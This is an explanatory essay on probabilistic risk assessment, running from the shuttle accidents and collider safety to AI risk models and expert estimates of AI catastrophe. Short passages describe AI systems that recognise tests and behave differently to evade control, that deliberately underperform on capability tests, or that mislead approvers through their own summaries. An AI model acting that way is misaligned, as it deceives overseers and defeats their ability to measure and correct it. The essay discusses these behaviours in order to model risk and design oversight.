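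The risk also rose at times. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam because of a federal directive, and more debris began to hit the shuttle. That raised the risk of losing a crew by about 80 percent, starting with a flight in December 1998. NASA's official estimate of that risk had reached its lowest point that year.

There is also some reason to doubt the retrospective figures. If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was only about 8 percent. Either NASA was lucky, or analysts who knew which parts had failed overestimated the risk from those parts.

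### Errors of method and errors of motive

Benjamin and colleagues roughly separated these two kinds of error. They removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to see what a detailed PRA would have found just before *Challenger*. The resulting risk was about five times lower than the retrospective figure, which implies an estimate of around 1 in 50. This fivefold gap is close to the size of the error in WASH-1400. The managers' 1 in 100,000 was 10,000 times lower than the retrospective figure. So the limits of the method would explain a factor of 5, and the remaining factor of 2,000 came from guessing when NASA could have calculated.

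The factor of 5 arises because a PRA includes only the accidents that its analysts think of and take seriously. This problem is greatest for new rockets. Cross and Vesely (2018) note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed much more often in early flights than PRAs predicted, because a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already fixed. Benjamin and colleagues compared the total risk of some early rockets with the risk from known causes. The total was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for the Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Analysts can add a margin for unknown causes, and these histories suggest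 how large it should be.

Analysts can also miss an accident that starts in one department and ends in another. In the early 1990s, NASA commissioned a PRA of the shuttle's heat-protection tiles, which traced part of the risk to foam falling off the fuel tank. Two years before the *Columbia* accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon pointed out that one NASA center managed the tank and another the tiles. The study did not predict that accident, because the foam that caused it hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material from the tiles. But the study had identified falling foam as a hazard, and NASA kept flying the shuttle despite that hazard.

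The other factor of 2,000 has more to do with NASA's need for the shuttle to be reliable. Feynman suggested that managers might have exaggerated its reliability to keep government funding, or that they sincerely believed their figure and had almost no communication with their engineers. Jones favors the political explanation. The shuttle had weak support in Congress, and NASA had also inflated the number of launches and the savings it promised.

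The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarizes, began with a similar suspicion but dropped it when she found that the managers had followed their rules. Each time a shuttle came home with damaged O-rings, the damage looked more normal, until people treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's account is the more worrying of the two because, if she is right, replacing the managers would not have helped. It also fits *Columbia* better. By 2003 NASA had respectable PRAs, but it still flew with a foam problem it had known about for years. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA's safety staff still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

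### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even an honest and careful calculation can contain a mistake, and this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

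Suppose a report calculates the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. Its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the readers should estimate the total risk at about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same arithmetic would have helped NASA. If a manager had allowed a 10 percent chance that the reasoning behind the 1 in 100,000 estimate was wrong, and in that case would have trusted the 1 in 50 failure rate of mature rockets, that manager should have put the overall risk at about 1 in 500.

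The chance of a serious flaw may even be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. Errors also happen in the hard sciences, even when lives are at stake. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

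Ord and colleagues' main example is the particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the moon or stars. One influential paper calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere, far more than the risk the paper had calculated.

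In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the argument had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can consult the record. They corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up, but the collider's operators had relied on a faulty argument for five years.

One remedy is to have several independent arguments. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole, physicists gave three arguments that it was safe, each needed only if the one before it failed. First, any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have lodged similar black holes in the Earth without harm. If that was also wrong, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers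 can still see.

The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the one-in-a-billion example, changing that chance from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the total risk from one in a million to about 2 in a billion. So the formula shows which numbers to distrust, but it doesn't produce a better number by itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a black-hole risk below 1 in 10^40, which is far smaller than the chance of an error in any chain of human reasoning.

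The formula pushes a risk upward when the calculated risk is close to zero, because almost any alternative is then higher. If someone calculates a risk of 10 percent and the argument is flawed, the true risk could easily be higher or lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with the debate over AI, notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Doubts about the arguments behind those figures are a reason to widen the range of estimates, but not necessarily to be more alarmed.

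### Why airliners are different

Airliners seem to contradict this. Regulators generally expect a maker of large aircraft to show that any given catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, proving that by testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Yet fatal accidents happen only around once in several million flights. Evidently, people can build a complicated machine with a tiny accident rate and know that the rate is tiny.

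The sociologist John Downer argues that confidence in a new airliner comes largely from the service record of older models that resemble it, rather than from calculations. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and each new airliner keeps most of what worked in the last one. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, investigators study every crash, and the whole fleet gets any repair that follows. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had no such record, and metal fatigue tore two apart in the air in 1954 before engineers understood the problem. Benjamin and colleagues cite data on aircraft and electrical equipment in which early failure rates were up to 12 times those of the mature systems.

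Aviation also learns from failures that hurt nobody. Feynman noted that the Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. NASA responded to many cracked blades in the shuttle's engines by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and under that definition no engine had failed.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a long safety record can be a poor guide once a design changes. The 737 had been flying for half a century when Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The record of earlier 737s provided little evidence about how safe the new software was. Two crashes in five months killed 346 people.

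A new technology has no long record, and if it changes quickly, the record it builds up soon goes out of date. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls this only a difference of degree, since the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either and people who have to decide must use whatever expert judgment exists. That is fair, but the difference is large, because the shuttle's engineers could study thousands of rocket flights and scorched O-rings from their own boosters. Airliners became safe because people fixed the faults behind crashes that killed hundreds at a time. Engineers can learn this way from a new technology's smaller failures, but not from a failure that nobody survives.

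## Can these engineering methods be applied to AI systems?

Rasmussen's team could calculate the chance of a meltdown because a reactor consists of pumps, valves and cables, and other industries had counted how often those fail. A language model has no such parts, and it can cause great harm while working as its makers intended, for instance by helping a criminal write software. Since 2025 several teams have therefore applied the engineers' methods to the chain of events between an AI system and the people it might harm, splitting the chain into steps and estimating the chance of each.

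### Hazard lists and probability bands

The attempt closest to nuclear practice is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a 2025 framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The assessor starts from a taxonomy with four branches: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to (such as a web browser or a bank account), and which parts of society it could affect. Under each entry, the assessor considers how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. For example, a system could know enough chemistry to help a poisoner, or so little that it tells a cleaner to mix products that are dangerous together.

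The assessor then traces paths forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system, much as reactor analysts combine event trees with fault trees. The framework also describes how a harm can grow along the way, for example when small errors accumulate or an adversary exploits them. For the likelihood, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Wisakanto's team suggests this formula:

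P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities are 90, 10 and 1 percent, their product is 0.09 percent. The assessor would report this as a band, perhaps "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", and combine it with a severity level on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic.

A band implies less precision than a single number, which is an advantage here. But the assessor still has to estimate the last probability to within a factor of ten or so, and there is no way to check that estimate for a harm that has never happened. The thorough search may also leave the assessor with an overwhelming choice of scenarios, according to Murray and colleagues.

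### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

Murray's team, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, model fewer scenarios in more detail. Their method has six steps: choose scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick test scores that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how a system with those scores would change each factor, and combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to espionage by the most capable states.

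One scenario is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A group of about ten criminals finds a server with an unpatched software flaw, breaks in, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands around $100,000.

Even for a world without AI, the team combined industry figures with guesses to estimate how many such groups exist. It assumed that eight large ransomware suppliers have about 700 criminal affiliates between them. It guessed that 200 of these are ten-person groups with the right skills and that 40 percent of those target companies of this size. Industry figures suggested that about 40 percent of attacks combine theft with encryption or some other second threat, and that 29 percent begin with a software flaw. Multiplying the 200 groups by these three percentages gives roughly 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

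The team measured the AI's ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, solved 55 percent of them. The team used this score to estimate the hardest puzzle that such a model could solve, then asked experts how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete each step of a real attack. No data link the puzzle to the attack, so this part of the estimate relies entirely on the experts' judgment.

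The table below shows how to calculate the scenario's yearly loss. The first two baseline figures come from the team, and the rest are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Basis of the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 10 | 13 | industry surveys and guesses |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 260 | staffing estimate and past attacks |
| Chance of breaking in | 25% | 30% | judgment |
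| Chance of running harmful code unnoticed | 50% | 60% | judgment |
| Chance of taking over the network | 40% | 50% | judgment |
| Chance of stealing and encrypting the files | 50% | 50% | judgment |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | victims' reports, in a real model |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $33 million | product of the above |

The inputs in the "with AI" column are all judgments, and they can't be checked against data as the baseline can. Multiplying the probabilities of the baseline's four steps gives a 2.5 percent chance of success, or five successful attacks per group per year, and the team's data on known ransomware affiliates suggest about three to six. No input in the "with AI" column is more than 30 percent above its baseline value, but the total more than triples because the increases multiply. An expert who expected half as large an increase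 in each input would have arrived at $19 million, and the benchmark could not show which estimate was right.

The real models use ranges instead of single numbers. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. For a probability, the analysts fit a Beta distribution, a curve that stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For counts and dollars they use a related curve with this mean:

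mean = (lower end + 4 × best guess + upper end) / 6

For a range of 1 to 40 with a best guess of 10, the mean number of groups is 13.5, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. The analysts then combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing repeatedly at random from each, as Rasmussen's team did for failure rates. The spread of results shows how unsure the experts are about the average year, but not how bad an exceptional year could be.

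### What the nine models found

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. The estimated risk was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

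That advice is sensible, given how the team produced the numbers. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part, which was enough to estimate only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. When both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their counts and dollar amounts were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

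In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that clumsy AI tools would get in the way of skilled hackers, which is possible. But the team also found that the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's lopsided ones. That difference alone lowers the mean, so it accounts for part of the apparent reduction in risk.

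To test its human reviewers, the team falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test used only one expert, but it suggests that people with experience of a danger can notice a wrong probability, and nobody has that kind of experience with an AI catastrophe.

### Networks of causes

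A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table at each event that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to judge when an AI system's contribution to cyberattacks becomes intolerable, with phishing as their example. Whether an employee clicks on a fake message might depend on how convincing it is and whether a filter caught it, and both of those might depend on whether the attacker used AI. The network can thus show one cause acting on several steps, and it can include the defenses. (Murray's team also combined its factors in a Bayesian network, but a simpler one in which the steps mostly just multiply.)

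A network also lets analysts revise their estimates as evidence arrives. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can run a phishing campaign unaided. The model then passes a test that a capable model would pass 80 percent of the time and an incapable one 20 percent of the time. The probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent, and the probabilities of all the later events change too.

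The tables grow quickly with the number of causes. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024, and an expert may have to fill in every row. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Such a diagram can go out of date within a year, as two attacks in 2025 showed. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent early that year to extort 17 organizations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A network diagram of the first attack would have shown a person directing each stage, so it would not have fit the second.

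### Where the comparison with reactors fails

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modeling discussed the difficulties that these approaches share. The first is making the list of scenarios complete. Reactor analysts assume that they can list most of the ways a plant can fail, and they still missed some important ones. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed set of uses, so its list can never be complete. Murray's team included a few novel elements but favored attacks that were already common. This allowed it to set baselines, but it also biased the selection against new kinds of attack. Since every omitted scenario would add to the total risk, the workshop suggested treating the estimates from many current risk models as lower bounds, which can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough.

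Another problem is that benchmarks show only that a capability exists, not how often people will use it or how much damage they will do with it. Benchmarks may also understate the capability. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have.

Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a 20 or an 80 percent chance of success, depending on how useful the AI turns out to be. If the steps vary independently, the attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time on average. If the AI is either useful at all four or useless at all four, the attack succeeds about 21 percent of the time. The AI is a common cause here,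 as the flood was in the earlier example. Murray's team reduced this problem somewhat by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert, so that an expert's pessimism about one step stayed paired with their pessimism about the others. Estimating the correlations directly is laborious, since ten inputs have 45 pairs.

The hardest problem is checking a risk model's estimates. There are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with, and companies and victims report even ordinary cyberattacks incompletely. As criminals come to use AI routinely, analysts will also find it harder to establish a baseline for how often attacks succeed without it.

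### Loss of control

In a misuse scenario, the criminals, their methods and their victims existed before the AI did, so an analyst can estimate how much the AI adds to the risk. This doesn't work for loss of control, because the risk without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. The analyst has to estimate the absolute risk from scratch, which is much harder than estimating a change. Murray's team met a small version of this problem when it considered amateurs attacking a uranium-processing plant, which it assumed does not happen today. Cybersecurity modelers can also draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics, but nobody has an equivalent list of the steps by which an AI system would escape control.

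Tests also provide weaker evidence, because an AI system may recognize a test and behave differently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would evade control if it could, and a test catches nine out of ten such models. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 1 percent. But if most such models recognize the test, so that it catches only one in ten, passing lowers the probability only to about 9 percent. Testers therefore need to know how often the test catches such models, but they cannot count the ones that evade it.

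Some models may also deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues write that this would make all their risk models underestimate risk at once, and that its probability would matter more than any other input. Ziosi and colleagues note that many safeguards are recent and some have never had sustained use in real conditions, so analysts have little data for estimating how often safeguards fail.

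### Methods that need no overall probability

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not require failure probabilities, so it can be used where they are unknown. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it on the view that many accidents come from poor control of a system rather than a broken part. The analyst maps which people and components give commands, what they control, and what information they receive. For every command, the analyst asks whether harm would follow if the controller failed to give it, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon. At Three Mile Island, the unsafe command was to cut back the emergency cooling, which operators did because of a misleading instrument.

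Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its servers whenever an employee approves. Approving a harmful change would be an unsafe command, and the employee could easily approve one if they saw only the agent's own summary. The remedy is to show the employee a log that the agent cannot edit. An analyst using STPA can find this remedy without estimating how often agents write misleading summaries. But STPA doesn't show whether this remedy matters more than another or when the system is safe enough, and it still depends on the analyst's imagination.

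A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company might argue that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, or that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried, and a reviewer can then challenge each claim. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have started to include safety cases in their procedures. Some researchers attach probabilities to the claims, but small differences in these estimates can greatly change the overall result. If a case depends on ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent when each is 95 percent likely, and about 90 percent when each is 99 percent likely.

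A safety case can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official inquiry found that the people who compiled its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases as a complement to risk models, because a safety case organizes evidence for a decision but is not meant to cover every danger or estimate how likely each one is.

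### What the evidence supports modeling now

The usual defense of these models is that they are useful even if the final number is poor. Writing down every input shows experts where they disagree and which step an attacker finds hardest. In the ransomware example, a safeguard that halves the chance of breaking in also halves the expected damage, whether the total is $19 million or $33 million. The workshop participants similarly noted that two models could give very different totals and still rank the safeguards in the same order.

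This is a good argument, though the results so far support it only weakly. In the nine cyber models, the most important step differed between scenarios, and in eight of them the estimates came from simulated experts. The halving also assumes that criminals who cannot break in by one method will not try another. For now, the bottlenecks these models identify are better treated as suggestions about what to test.

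A better reason to write down numbers is that they can be proved wrong. One of the ransomware models predicts that each criminal group will launch substantially more attacks once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. Such an increase would be hard to attribute to AI alone, since attackers' tools keep changing. But if attacks did not increase that much, the model would need correcting, whereas nobody could refute a warning that the risk will rise "significantly".

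The evidence is good enough to model common cybercrime, where attempts and losses recur and at least some are recorded. For rarer dangers, researchers can measure how much AI helps with single steps by comparing how novices perform a task with and without it. The scarcity of biological attacks in recent years also puts an upper limit on their baseline risk.

These methods do not produce an estimate of catastrophic risk. The cyber models calculate average losses in dollars, and Murray's team says they probably understate the total where rare, extreme losses make up much of it. For loss of control, developers can measure individual steps, such as how often a monitoring system catches sabotage planted by testers, but they do not yet have a sound basis for multiplying those rates into an overall probability.

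## What does a 10 percent chance of extinction rest on?

Researchers estimate the overall probability of an AI catastrophe mostly by judgment. In September 2026, just after a colleague resigned over the danger, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as people intend, posted on X that there was a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers current risks low, so the estimate must depend mostly on systems that nobody has built yet. Maxwell also describes the 10 percent as the chance "without proper safeguards", but the sentence Hubinger posted does not include that condition.

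Critics objected more to the number than to the warning. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job assume that an expert worked it out from evidence. In the COVID debates, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but Gold sees nothing similar for AI extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and listed other people's estimates, from "more than 0" for Sam Altman of OpenAI to more than 95 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

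In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what such a forecast is for. He describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. A correct probability of extinction could be just as little help to a government that doesn't know which danger to guard against.

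Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, made a related complaint using a standard formula that defines risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of that value. If AI kills people by helping someone design a virus, the hazard is the virus, and whether anyone can make one deadly enough to cause extinction is a question for biologists. A single percentage from an AI researcher therefore includes guesses about several fields in which the researcher has no special knowledge.

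### Ten percent of what, and by when?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an extinction probability is informative only if its time limit, assumptions, evidence and the outcome it refers to are clear. These details are easily lost. Shendruk, for example, restated Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent over a decade as the chance of extinction by 2030. If the danger were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent, so the restatement more than doubled the estimated risk for that period.

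Three other groups arrived at 10 percent in 2026, and each meant something different by it. Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models a survey question for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The University of Queensland (2026) reported the views of experts who were asked about 24 kinds of AI risk, with a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The third figure, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys regularly.

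| Source | Probability | Outcome | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| AI models, median (Kauk) | 10% | extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | none |
| LEAP experts, median, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | by 2100 |
| Experts (University of Queensland) | more than 10% for each of 18 risks | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy | within 5 years, if nobody acts |

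One severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so the last row is compatible with a negligible risk of extinction. Even if 10 percent of humanity died, about 800 million people, more people would be alive than in 2000. The estimates below therefore separate extinction from catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to estimate extinction risk carefully was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning to one another and could earn money by persuading others.

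The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 as 20 percent among experts and 9 percent among superforecasters. The medians for human extinction from any cause were 6 and 1 percent. The medians for extinction caused by AI were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The AI experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of AI extinction at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more.

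Months of argument changed few minds. People who share their evidence and still disagree by a factor of fifty are probably starting from different assumptions, and who took part may have affected which assumptions were common. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

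The wording of the question can matter even more than the choice of people. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought that the tournament's participants would be less easily swayed, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an answer by a factor of 600.

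### Estimates from 2026

LEAP's ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. It also asked how the answer would change in a slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in a rapid one, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

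In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which four leading AI models forecast similar events every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short rationale. AIRO's headline figure is the median of the four probabilities. The launch report, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the results from September 10.

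| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates are fairly close to the experts' for 2030 but three times as high for 2050. The models also differ from one another. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5 percent. Because the models' estimates vary fivefold, the second decimal place in "0.47 percent" means very little.

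None of these figures is a chance of extinction. The largest recent source for that is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. Kauk reports that 1,321 researchers answered, and that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A journalist could accurately report either 5 percent as the typical answer or 16 percent as the average.

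### No reference class and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such numbers. They accept that anyone may forecast extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to policies that restrict people's freedom on the basis of a forecast. A government that forbids a company to release a model owes that company an explanation, and a forecaster's belief does not count as one. Narayanan and Kapoor then look for a justification in past cases, in theory and in the forecaster's own judgment.

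Insurers can rely on past cases because one year's drivers resemble the next year's. Political events resemble past cases less closely. In 2015, a forecaster estimating the odds of a Greek exit from the eurozone had no earlier exit to study, but could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI extinction differs from these cases only in degree, but they think the difference is enormous. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

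The choice of reference class also determines the estimate. Someone who compares AI with electricity will conclude that new technologies don't wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species and, as Benthall recounts, suggests asking a chicken what living with one is like. No data can show which comparison is better.

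A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the closest equivalent is a calculation of how much computing power would match a human brain. Its assumptions are much less certain, and it doesn't address whether humans would keep control.

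The remaining basis for the estimate is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that the tournament's participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. They concluded that these forecasters had no special knowledge that made their hunches better than other people's.

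### Can a track record expose exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a calculation to argue that a forecaster's track record is almost no evidence of how well they judge tiny probabilities. They are replying to the idea that a forecaster with no theory might still deserve trust after many accurate forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The accurate forecaster always reports the true probability. The cautious forecaster does the same, except that they report 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The logarithmic scoring rule scores each forecast as the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

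The two forecasters' scores differ only on the 1 percent of questions where the true probability is below 1 percent, and only slightly there. If the lowest probability the cautious forecaster ever gives is ε, here 0.01, the accurate forecaster's average advantage is about ε²/4 per question, or 0.000025. Luck makes the score on a single question vary by about 0.3, so the average over n questions varies by about 0.3/√n. That variation shrinks to the size of the advantage only when n reaches about 140 million. So Narayanan and Kapoor say it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that the cautious forecaster is less accurate. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

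So many questions are needed partly because the two forecasters answer different ones, so luck affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the effect of luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. The cautious forecaster would expect 10 of those 1,000 events to happen, but only about 5 would.

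So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. Researchers could detect it by asking many people the same questions about rare events. But the questions would have to be about events like floods and bank failures, and someone who estimates the risk of floods well may still estimate the risk from AI badly. Their case depends mostly on the lack of a reference class, and the calculation adds less to it than it seems to.

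### Which way do the errors go?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that in some circles a high estimate is a sign of commitment to the cause.

Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under a logarithmic rule, anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinitely bad score. An unsure forecaster also gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Suppose a forecaster finds one in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 10 percent equally plausible. The middle value is 1 in 1,000, but the average is 3.4 percent. Reporting 3.4 percent is defensible, since someone with those beliefs would also consider a bet at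 those odds fair. But one high value can determine almost the whole average, even if the argument for it is weak.

Modesty can cause a similar problem. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

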